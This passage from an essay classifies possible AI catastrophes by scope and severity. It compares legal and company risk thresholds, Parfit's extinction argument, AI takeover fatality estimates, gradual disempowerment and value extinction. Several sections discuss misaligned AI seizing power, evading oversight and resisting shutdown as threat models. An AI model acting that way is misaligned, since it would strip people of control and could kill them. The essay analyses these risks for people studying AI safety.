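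A threshold based on the number of people affected also needs a minimum harm per person. Without one, ozone thinning would easily meet the threshold because it exposed almost everyone to slightly more radiation, yet few people would class it with the Black Death. If a trivial harm to everyone would meet a threshold, the threshold measures scope but not severity.

### The thresholds in AI laws and company policies

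Legislators and AI companies also use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

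As New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, the RAISE Act similarly defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least 1 billion dollars of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments modelled largely on California's law, so the amended text is the correct source for New York's law.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to the EU's AI Act. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk from the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code gives no casualty figure, but it singles out four such risks for every signatory to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and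 nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Company thresholds fall between those in the state laws and the 2008 book. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as its example of catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework mainly uses "critical capability levels", which describe what a model must be able to do before the company adds protections. Companies revise these documents often, so figures from them are only safe to quote with the document's date.

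The table places the smallest event that would meet each numerical threshold.

| Text and term | Smallest harm that counts | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025): catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Local | Terminal for the dead, endurable for others |
| RAISE Act as first passed (June 2025): critical harm | 100 killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Local | Terminal for the dead, endurable for others |
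| EU code (2025): systemic risk | No number | At least a significant part of the EU market | Not specified |
| OpenAI (April 2025): severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Local | Terminal for the dead, endurable for others |
| Anthropic (September 2023): catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Local | Terminal for the dead, endurable for others |
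| Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008): global catastrophe | Clearly met at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion; clearly not met at 10,000 deaths or $10 billion | Global | Terminal for the dead, endurable for others |
| Grey and Segerie: catastrophic risk | About a tenth of humanity affected | Global | Endurable, since recovery must be possible |

A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. An AI incident of that size would be catastrophic under California's definition, but it would sit in the local row of the grid, four or five orders of magnitude below a global catastrophe. The low threshold is reasonable for a law, since legislators want companies to report and prevent trouble long before it threatens a civilisation. But the word may mean something different in a forecast about humanity, so readers need to know how many deaths a company means before they compare such a forecast with its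 statement that a model poses little or great "catastrophic risk".

The money thresholds also vary relative to the casualty thresholds. Dividing dollars by deaths gives the loss equivalent to one casualty under each definition. For Bostrom and Cirkovic it is 1 million dollars at both ends of their range. It is 20 million in SB 53 and 10 million in the original RAISE bill, both of which count serious injuries as well as deaths. OpenAI's figures are too loose for an exact ratio, but 200 billion dollars and 2,000 people would give 100 million. Nobody presented these ratios as the price of a life, but the higher the ratio, the larger a purely financial disaster must be, relative to a deadly one, to cross the threshold. On the grid, a purely financial disaster is endurable however large the loss, unless it goes on to kill people or ruin their lives permanently.

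Almost none of these texts treats permanent loss as a separate category. SB 53 covers a model that evades control, but only if the evasion contributes to the casualties or damage that the law's definition requires. An AI that took lasting control of institutions without killing anyone or destroying property could fall outside that definition. The EU code comes closer, since it names loss of control as a systemic risk and lists difficulty of reversal as one of the features that can make a risk systemic. In OpenAI's framework, one of the criteria for deciding which dangers to track is whether the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

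Grey and Segerie do separate the categories. Their existential category includes permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. In an optional note, they also describe suffering risks as a special class of existential risk. None of the laws or company definitions above has an equivalent for mass suffering, so a company could comply with all of them without considering whether its systems might cause an enormous number of minds to suffer.

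### A disaster that kills eighty million people

In the mildest ending of the calculator story, engineers shut the AI down and the survivors rebuild. To place this ending on the grid, suppose that the blackouts kill eighty million people.

The toll is about 1 per cent of the people now alive, which is within the range of estimates for the 1918 influenza. It is eight times the minimum Bostrom and Cirkovic set for a global catastrophe and more than a million times the minimum in SB 53. The event also meets the threshold of serious harm to a tenth of humanity if, as seems likely, the blackouts seriously harmed 800 million people. The outcome is terminal for those who died and endurable for most survivors, and it lasts as long as the rebuilding takes.

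Such a catastrophe is not existential, because later generations could still have nearly everything they might have had without it. If the surviving population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would replace the lost numbers in about a year. Even if nine people in ten died, the same growth rate would return the population to its old size in about 230 years. That rate may be far too optimistic for people living among ruins, and restoring the population would not necessarily restore civilisation. But even if recovery took ten thousand years, that would be a hundred-thousandth of the billion years for which Bostrom supposes Earth stays habitable.

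The deaths still matter, and the grid records them in the terminal column. But calling a catastrophe "existential" adds a claim about the future, which a death toll can't establish by itself. People who infer "existential" from "unimaginably many deaths" can catch the error by removing the number from their description and checking whether anything left shows that humanity could not recover. Nothing else in the calculator story shows this. If the engineers had failed and the AI had kept control permanently, the catastrophe would have been existential, whether it killed the same eighty million people or nobody.

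### When a survivable disaster leads to a permanent one

Someone worried about extinction may reply that this separation is too sharp, because a catastrophe that humanity survives could make extinction more likely. After eighty million deaths, survivors might fight over what is left, or hand more of their affairs to machines because so many doctors, engineers and officials had died. Governments in a hurry to rebuild might accept AI systems with less testing than they would once have required. Grey and Segerie describe interactions of this kind, in which competition leads developers to deploy systems before testing them properly, and misuse can corrupt the training of a model that then pursues the wrong goals.

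The reply is correct, and it affects how much effort the prevention of survivable disasters deserves, though not their cell. The quantity to add is the *increase* in probability that the disaster causes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster like the one above, and that it would raise the later chance of a permanent catastrophe from 5 per cent to 8 per cent. The disaster then contributes

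0.10 × (0.08 − 0.05) = 0.003

or 0.3 percentage points of existential risk. Multiplying by the full 8 per cent would give 0.8 points, most of which would have been there anyway.

These numbers are invented, and researchers disagree about the real ones. Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance that a collapse becomes existential at roughly 10 per cent, while Grey and Segerie, citing 2020 work by Luisa Rodriguez, call a collapse without recovery possible but extremely improbable. Neither estimate settles the AI case, because both concern whether people could rebuild. People in a damaged world might rebuild their cities and still make worse decisions about superintelligence.

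A disaster that plainly came from AI might even lower the later risk, by frightening governments into controls they would otherwise have refused. The ozone hole gives this idea some support, because governments agreed on a treaty within a few years of seeing the damage. But they were restricting a limited set of industrial chemicals that manufacturers could replace. Superintelligence would be far more valuable to whoever controlled it, and a frightened government might decide to build its own first.

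Even a good response would probably need several attempts. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators were wrong about feedstocks, and almost forty years later their successors can still correct the mistake, though the ozone layer will recover some years later than it would have. After a survivable AI disaster, people could likewise find out what their first rules had missed, provided that the next failure was survivable too.

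## Placing extinction and permanent loss of control

An outcome belongs in the pan-generational row if the loss is permanent and reaches all or almost all later generations. The destruction of one people is permanent but does not qualify, because the descendants of everyone else escape it. A thousand-year dark age harms dozens of generations but does not qualify either, because it ends. A pan-generational outcome that is also terminal in severity is existential.

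Permanence is the harder condition to establish because it means that recovery will never happen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that a collapse is irreversible. One also needs a reason why recovery would remain impossible. With extinction, the reason is that nobody is left to recover. For any other outcome, one has to identify the obstacle, such as an AI that can defeat every attempt to remove it, because the size of the damage and the length of the disruption don't establish permanence on their own.

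### Bostrom's four classes

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes in 2013. He defined them in terms of "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | What happens | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | An AI-designed virus kills everyone, and the machines then break down |
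| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A regime uses AI to block new technology for good |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Machines without consciousness replace people and run a rich civilisation that nobody experiences |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | A thriving civilisation meets a hostile alien intelligence |

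Extinction and stagnation are descriptive classes, because an observer could check whether anyone was alive and what their technology could do without deciding whether their lives were worth living. Flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require a value judgement, because "dismally" means the future contains only a small part of the value it could have had. People who agree on every fact about such a future can still disagree about how to classify it.

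Stagnation would be hard to sustain forever. Bostrom thinks people would probably rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why people wouldn't rebuild. An endless cycle of collapses would need a more unusual cause, one strong enough to bring down civilisation each time but too weak to kill everyone. It would also have to recur even though each new civilisation could learn from the last. The longer the cycle goes on, the more likely people are to either escape it or die out.

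Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all Earth-originating intelligent life, not just *Homo sapiens*, so a superintelligence built on Earth seems to qualify. If it killed every human and went on to master nature, humanity in his sense would have survived and reached technological maturity, and the outcome would be a flawed realisation. Classifying the calculator story's extinction ending therefore requires a value judgement after all, though hardly anyone would find that judgement difficult. Sienicki and Sienicki use the biological meaning, in which extinction leaves no living member of the species. They class extinction as existential because they assume it also ends humanity's prospects, and they accept that an analyst who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the classification. It helps to check whether both authors would count machine successors as survivors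 before comparing their claims about "human extinction".

### Why the last one per cent counts for so much

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, though he expected most people to think the reverse. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion more, so if some people survived, nearly all of human history could still be ahead.

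A war that killed 99 per cent of the 8.3 billion people alive would kill about 8.2 billion. A war that killed everyone would kill another 83 million and, by Bostrom's estimate, also prevent 10^16 future lives on Earth, which is more than a million times the toll of the smaller war.

That is also the lowest of his estimates. If people settle other star systems, he puts the lower bound at 10^34 years of human life, or 10^32 lives of a century each. If most future minds run on computers, the bound rises to 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives. The first of these larger figures depends on space settlement being possible, and the second also depends on simulated brains having experiences that matter as much as a person's. Every version of the argument depends on the assumptions that lives are usually good, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't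 depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. Under some moral views, the last assumption is false and future lives have no weight.

On these assumptions, even small reductions in existential risk are important. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves an expected hundred million lives (10^-8 × 10^16).

Parfit's ranking also depends on a factual assumption about the survivors. Let *s* be the chance that a peaceful world reaches the long future, and *r* the chance that the one per cent who survive the war do. Counting only future lives, going from peace to the 99 per cent war loses (*s* − *r*) × 10^16 expected lives, and going from that war to extinction loses another *r* × 10^16. The second loss is larger only if *r* is more than half of *s*. Someone who shares all of Parfit's values can therefore still reject his ranking if they doubt that 83 million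 survivors would ever rebuild.

### Whether other people agree with Parfit

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested the comparison on 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80 per cent instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dead or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dead. The table shows the share who chose the second difference, as Parfit would have.

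| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

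Most participants answered as Parfit expected. Schubert and colleagues conclude that they focused on the immediate deaths and neglected the long-term consequences. The zebra version supports this explanation, since people presumably feel less for zebras. The sterilisation version also supports it in the British sample, but its effect in the American sample was not statistically significant.

The results for the last two versions are harder to interpret. The plain question doesn't mention recovery, the reminder says it is possible, and the utopia version says it will happen. Some participants may therefore have changed their answers because they assumed a higher *r*, rather than because they had started thinking about the future. The 86 per cent figure comes from only 28 people, many of whom had probably met Parfit's argument before.

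Newer surveys suggest that the public gives some weight to the future. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that between 66 and 70 per cent of its American and Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad, while most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Yet when Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People can evidently agree that extinction destroys the future without sharing Parfit's view of how much worse that makes it.

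### Three endpoints

"AI takeover" and "human extinction" often appear as if they were one event. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three permanent endpoints:

- Human extinction: no living humans remain.
- Irreversible civilisational collapse: humans may survive, but they can never restore the capacity for a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment: people lose all meaningful influence over civilisation's course and every realistic means of regaining it, even if they remain numerous and prosperous.

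A takeover could lead to any of these endpoints, but each concerns a different quantity (biological survival, civilisational capacity or human agency), and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that these need not share a scale. In a world of ten billion healthy but powerless people, humans have lost their agency, while ten thousand free people living in ruins have kept theirs but lost civilisation and most of the population. Scoring both worlds on a single severity scale would hide a judgement about how many lives freedom is worth. A practical approach is to place each outcome on the grid and note beside it which of the three quantities people have lost.

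The endpoints can overlap, which complicates calculating the total risk. Suppose each of the three has a 10 per cent chance of happening. The chance of avoiding them all would be about 73 per cent if they were independent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), 90 per cent if they always happened together, and 70 per cent if no two could happen together. Three separate forecasts therefore don't give the total risk unless the forecasters also say how the endpoints are related.

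People can also reach an endpoint without a global catastrophe ever occurring, for example by losing their influence gradually. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore include a separate term for such futures when they add up existential risk. Leaving that term out amounts to assuming that these futures have zero probability.

### Sudden and gradual routes

Today's AI systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report as summarised in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so that judgement may not hold for long.

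*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the usual view the "decisive" hypothesis. It fits the philosopher Toby Ord's description of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and not a set of events that are bad in sum. The paper contrasts this with an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, slowly weaken institutions until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed sets off an unrecoverable collapse. On this account, harms that each belong in the local or global row can together produce a pan-generational one. The individual harms still stay in their own rows, for the same reason that a collapse which might lead to extinction stays in its own cell.

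*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose control without a coup or a final shock. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because those institutions cannot run without human work. About 60 per cent of US GDP goes to labour. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages disappear and most people lose their power as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to its citizens. Companies that don't keep humans in charge outcompete those that do, and can use their wealth to shape laws and opinion against any attempt to reverse the process.

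Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two results of gradual disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. Because the same process could leave people in such different conditions, the term "gradual disempowerment" doesn't by itself establish how severe the outcome is.

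Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies they describe slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people in real societies argue, organise and fight over new technology. However far a loss of control had gone, it would not yet be permanent if enough people could still force a reversal.

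However, the strikes and revolts behind this objection worked partly because rulers depended on workers and soldiers. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Jedlička gives good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. The objection is weaker against the claim that people would have little left to bargain with once AI can do all the work and all the fighting, so resistance would have to succeed before then.

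### How many people a takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of all people would die in expectation, and the chance of literal extinction would be about 25 per cent. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative, but they set out the reasoning step by step.

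He considers three ways in which people might die:

1. The AIs' industry expands until it destroys the conditions for human life. He puts extinction from this cause at 15 per cent.
2. Killing people helps the AIs to seize or keep power, which adds 5 per cent.
3. The AIs actively want people dead, or want to alter them in ways that amount to death, which adds 4 per cent.

Together these come to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so expected deaths are about half the population (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

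The estimate for industrial expansion depends on how little the AIs would give up by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least such a preference, either from their training or because someone else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward them for sparing people. He also gives a 20 per cent chance that a slight preference would fail to save most people, for example because rival AIs were racing one another.

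Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree. Their answer to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, is "Not in the way that matters." They argue that an AI could end up with many slightly human-like preferences, most of which would not give people even a slightly nice future. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes likewise put the chance that the AIs would care "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The word "cheap" is also a problem, because a billionth of the reachable universe may still be an entire galaxy, and an AI that always wanted more would give up a galaxy only if it valued human lives above everything else it could do with it.

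Nobody can test these numbers. Most of the disagreement is about the 85 per cent, and the main question is what effects of training remain in an AI that has already turned against its makers. Someone who replaced that figure with 10 per cent and kept the rest of the reasoning would expect extinction in most takeovers.

Some outcomes could also count as extinction under Greenblatt's definitions but not under those of Sienicki and Sienicki, or the reverse. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains into something very different against their will, though they would still be living members of the species. He doesn't count people as dead if they willingly have their minds copied onto computers, though a world containing only such copies would have no living *Homo sapiens*.

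A forecast should separate extinction from permanent loss of control. Someone who accepts Greenblatt's figures and gives takeover a 20 per cent chance should report a 5 per cent chance of extinction and a 15 per cent chance that some people survive without power. Reporting "a 20 per cent chance that AI kills us all" would overstate the chance of extinction fourfold and leave out the more likely result of a takeover.

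### A comfortable life without power

In the calculator story's disempowerment ending, the AI leaves people the Earth and enough to live on. Suppose at least a billion people live there at any time for the next billion years, with good food, excellent medicine and no war. They raise families, make music and elect local councils. But the AI doesn't let them build spacecraft or AI systems of their own, and nothing they do can change the arrangement. The AI uses the rest of the reachable universe for its own purposes. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a future broadly like this as a likely result of the current course of AI development.

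Permanent loss of control is plainly pan-generational in scope. Its severity is less clear, because defining existential risk in terms of humanity's "potential" leaves open what that potential is.

| Meaning of "potential" | What people have lost | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Good human lives on Earth | Little or nothing | Endurable at most, not existential |
| Good human lives anywhere in the reachable universe | All but one part in 10^16 | Terminal, existential |
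| Humanity's ability to choose its own course | All of it | Terminal, existential |
| Whatever Earth-originating intelligence achieves, AI included | Depends on what the AI does elsewhere | Existential only if the AI's civilisation has little value |

The figure in the second row comes from Bostrom's estimates. People keep the 10^16 lives that the Earth can support but lose the rest of the 10^32 that biological humans could have lived among the stars. The loss is zero under the estimate that counts only lives on Earth.

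Judging severity person by person doesn't settle how to classify this outcome either. Bostrom classed a life sentence in prison as terminal because it stops people from living the sort of life they aspire to. In this future, someone who wants a family and a garden can have both, but someone who wants to explore space or help govern the world can't, and neither can any of their descendants.

Kulveit and colleagues consider such an outcome an enormous loss even if the quality of life never falls below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing. Bostrom's paper also supports this view. He argues that people may not yet know what the best future would be, so they have reason to preserve their ability to recognise value and change direction. He imagines a reliable genie that grants humanity any future it asks for, and warns that people might choose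 one that only looked good at the time. The inhabitants of the comfortable Earth would also be unable to change direction if their future proved worse than it looked, and they would never have chosen it.

Their comfort would also depend entirely on the AI. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post about the work of Kulveit and colleagues, concludes that, once disempowerment happens, it is "unlikely that humans survive it for long". Even a very reliable AI might not be reliable enough. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of withdrawing support each century, people could expect about a hundred million good years, only a tenth of the time the Earth could remain habitable.

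One argument against calling permanent loss of control a catastrophe is that hardly anyone today has a noticeable influence on the course of civilisation, and many people have far worse lives than the ones imagined here. Defenders of the label can reply that people now have influence together, through institutions they can change. Sienicki and Sienicki have this kind of agency in mind, and they don't require people to supervise every decision. The reply is persuasive for people who can remove their governments, but less so for the many who can't, whose main loss would be the hope of change.

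Calling this outcome an existential catastrophe wouldn't mean that people should prevent it whatever the consequences. Bostrom notes that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. If the only alternative were extinction, most people would choose the comfortable Earth, and they could still call it an existential catastrophe.

A commenter on the same post about gradual disempowerment goes further and says that losing power is acceptable if "a better and smarter system" replaces human control. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they have "broad cosmopolitan values", which are not limited to humans, but expect AIs not to fulfil them. They and the commenter could therefore both use the table's last definition of potential and still disagree about the cell, because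 they expect the AI to do different things with the rest of the universe.

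## Placing value extinction

In the comfortable Earth scenario, people live well while an AI uses the rest of the universe for its own purposes. If nobody alive today would see any worth in those purposes, the outcome is also a value extinction. Sotala and Gloor take the idea from Yudkowsky. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), he argues that people could build an AI with good results, but that the wise way to do so is to have it learn human values in detail and inherit them.

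Sotala and Gloor's definition requires *all* present-day humans to find the AI's values worthless. Taken literally, one person who saw worth in those values could stop a future from qualifying, so it makes more sense to read "all" as "nearly all". The definition also concerns the AI's values, not every life that people lead under them, so a future could qualify even if some children in it had happy childhoods.

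Permanent disempowerment depends on who controls the future and value extinction on what the controller values, so either can occur without the other. Value extinction can also coincide with human extinction, because under its definition some form of humanity "may" survive but need not.

| | The AI's values are worthless to humans | The AI's values are good by human standards |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive without power | Value extinction and permanent disempowerment | Permanent disempowerment only |
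| No humans survive | Value extinction and human extinction | Human extinction only, with worthy successors |

### How a nearly right goal could produce nothing of worth

It may seem odd to expect an AI's values to be worthless when its makers would be trying to give it good ones. Yudkowsky's argument for expecting this has four steps:

1. Human values have many parts, and no short rule generates them all.
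2. Leaving out a single part can ruin the result.
3. A powerful AI pursues the goal it has, even if its makers meant something else.
4. An AI whose goal is only nearly right would therefore create a future of almost no worth.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, supports the claim that human value has many parts with a list by the philosopher William Frankena. The list includes life, consciousness, pleasure, truth, beauty, love, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, all of which people seem to value for their own sake. The example of freedom suggests that happiness doesn't explain the rest. An AI that wanted only happiness and had little power might well give people a little more freedom, since this often makes them happier. With enough power, it could produce more happiness by keeping a vast number of brains at maximum happiness,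 with no freedom at all.

Arbital also has a thought experiment in which someone explains "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When corrected, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. Each correction adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

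The claim that no short rule would work is harder to support. Arbital points out that most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description, and at most about one in 10^24 can be cut to 990 bytes. But this applies to strings picked at random, and human values aren't random. A short program can also produce something that looks patternless, such as the digits of pi. Arbital concedes that there is no general proof and relies partly on the poor record of past attempts to find a short rule, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of all value to pleasure.

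Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* uses three imaginary minds to argue that omitting one human value can be enough to cause value extinction. A mind that shares every human value except the dislike of repetition finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. A mind that values the feelings of discovery and love, but not real discoveries or real lovers, gives itself the feelings. A mind that values everything except experience makes genuine discoveries that nobody enjoys, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

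In Arbital's version, an AI that has 950 of the 1,000 bytes needed to specify a good life might achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent of it. Whether that is plausible depends on how the parts of value combine. If ten equally important parts add up, losing one removes a tenth of the total, but if they multiply, a zero for any part makes the whole future worthless.

The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill model the value of the future as a product of factors in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In their toy model, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5. Each added factor therefore halves the expected value of the future, which is about 0.03 with five factors.

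Multiplying values together, so that losing any one reduces the total to zero, suits some human values better than others. Few people would call a universe without humour worthless, even if it would be poorer, but a universe without consciousness comes much closer to having no value. *Value is Fragile* allows for this difference, since it claims only that more than one value is essential, not that every value is. Its argument therefore applies only if an AI omits an essential one.

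A superintelligence would have to judge any change to its goal by the goal it already has. This is the reply to the common objection that it would notice how silly its goal was and change it. For example, the paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that takes whatever action leads to the most paperclips. It would not give up paperclips for friendship, even if it understood that humans disagree with its goal, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips.

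The paperclip story has two versions. In Bostrom's, a factory owner tells an AI to make paperclips, and it converts the Earth and then much of space into paperclips. Yudkowsky says he meant an AI whose training leaves it with a goal that nobody chose, which happens to be best satisfied by tiny molecular shapes something like paperclips. More careful instructions might prevent the disaster in Bostrom's version, but they would help less in Yudkowsky's because the AI never adopts the instructions as its goal.

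A future could be worthless and still far surpass our civilisation in output. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a society of machines, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. It is far more complex than anything on Earth today and has a booming economy and highly advanced technology, but no one in it is conscious.

### Why value extinction shares the zero point with extinction

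The zero point is the value of a future with no sentient beings. A dead Earth has that value, and so does a galaxy of paperclips made by an unconscious machine. Extinction and value extinction can therefore both have zero value, and on the grid both are pan-generational in scope and terminal in severity.

If people survive, "zero" can only be an approximation of the future's value. In the comfortable Earth scenario, people live only one part in 10^16 of the lives they could have lived among the stars. That fraction rounds to zero, but it still amounts to 10^16 good lives. Anyone who would mind those lives ending early means "almost nothing by comparison" rather than zero, and should state the comparison.

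Assigning both human extinction and value extinction a value of zero also leaves out how they come about. Human extinction usually involves killing eight billion people, whereas value extinction might kill nobody. Anyone who cares about people now alive, and not just about the total value of the far future, has a reason to prefer value extinction.

Extinction could also turn out better than value extinction because it may leave room for other civilisations. In a supplement to MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Philip Trammell judge it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop a civilisation if a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals. They give about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. A paperclip maximiser would prevent both by using up the Earth and the galaxies aliens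 might have settled. If the aliens would have put those galaxies to good use, the maximiser's effect on the universe is strongly negative. These odds are guesses, but it is fairly clear that an AI that kills everyone and then breaks down leaves more room for others than one that expands forever.

### Whether a universe of AIs would be worth nothing

An AI that made only paperclips might still have experiences. In a discussion with readers of *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky gave a medium probability that a paperclip maximiser would have something like pleasure and pain, and a low probability that it would share the human taste for novelty. If it does feel pleasure and pain, then on any view that counts experience, its future lies either above or below the zero point.

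How much an AI's own life would be worth depends on what makes any life go well. Forethought distinguishes three main accounts of this, which have very different implications for machines.

| Account of wellbeing | What counts | Unconscious paperclip maximiser | Blissful machines without knowledge or friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Good and bad experiences | Nothing | Possibly the best future of all |
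| Objective list | Knowledge, friendship and beauty as well | Little or nothing | Almost nothing |
| Preference satisfaction | Getting what one wants | Possibly a lot, if the wants of an unconscious system count | A lot, if the machines want nothing else |

The blissful machines would not meet Sotala and Gloor's definition, since some present-day hedonists would welcome them. Many other people would say the same future has no value. When two people disagree about whether an outcome is a value extinction, it helps to compare their accounts of wellbeing before arguing about the AI.

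The case for valuing AI successors rests on impartiality. If joy matters, it is hard to see why it should matter only in biological brains. The philosopher Peter Singer told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would fight on the side of invading aliens if they would be happier on Earth than humans are. Pressman adds that our own descendants will come to differ from us anyway, much as we differ from the people of 1500, who would find our society strange and offensive. Few people think this makes the future worthless.

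Pressman estimates that a successor species might achieve 70 per cent of the value of a human future, but he applies this estimate only to successors close to us in temperament. He imagines minds that grew out of a model trained on human culture, keep learning, and find roughly the same things rewarding as people do. He would still consider it an atrocity if they killed humanity. He also warns against excusing a poor successor by arguing that even 1 per cent of the universe's potential is an enormous amount, because that argument could justify almost any replacement.

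*Value is Fragile* replies to this kind of generosity towards alien minds. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand, but he argues that wanting such a galaxy is itself a human value. Evolution happened to give some people a taste for variety and for minds unlike their own, and an AI without that taste has no reason to produce either. On this view, people who would let the future go its own way imagine the interesting aliens of science fiction, but they would get something like paperclips.

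*Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* applies the same reasoning to a proposal that developers should at least make sure AI is conscious. Consciousness may be necessary for a good future, but it is far from sufficient. Without alignment, developers would be betting that conscious systems picked more or less at random tend to make good things happen.

The reply is strong against the view that any intelligent successor would be good enough, but weaker against Pressman, who agrees that successors need particular traits and thinks AI developers are fairly likely to produce them. Yudkowsky has described a good future as one with "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun", and Pressman accepts that as a test. He gives an 80 per cent chance that AI successors would be conscious, 90 per cent that there would be many of them rather than a single mind, 90 per cent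 that they would get bored, 80 per cent that they would avoid simply stimulating their own reward signal, and 90 per cent that they would keep learning. He expects boredom because predictive models tend to get stuck in loops and a useful agent needs some way out of them.

If all five traits were essential and independent, the chance of getting all of them would be about 47 per cent (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). It would be higher if the traits tend to occur together, as they might if useful agents need most of them. It would be lower if the list omits something essential, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest.

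### What language models show about the argument

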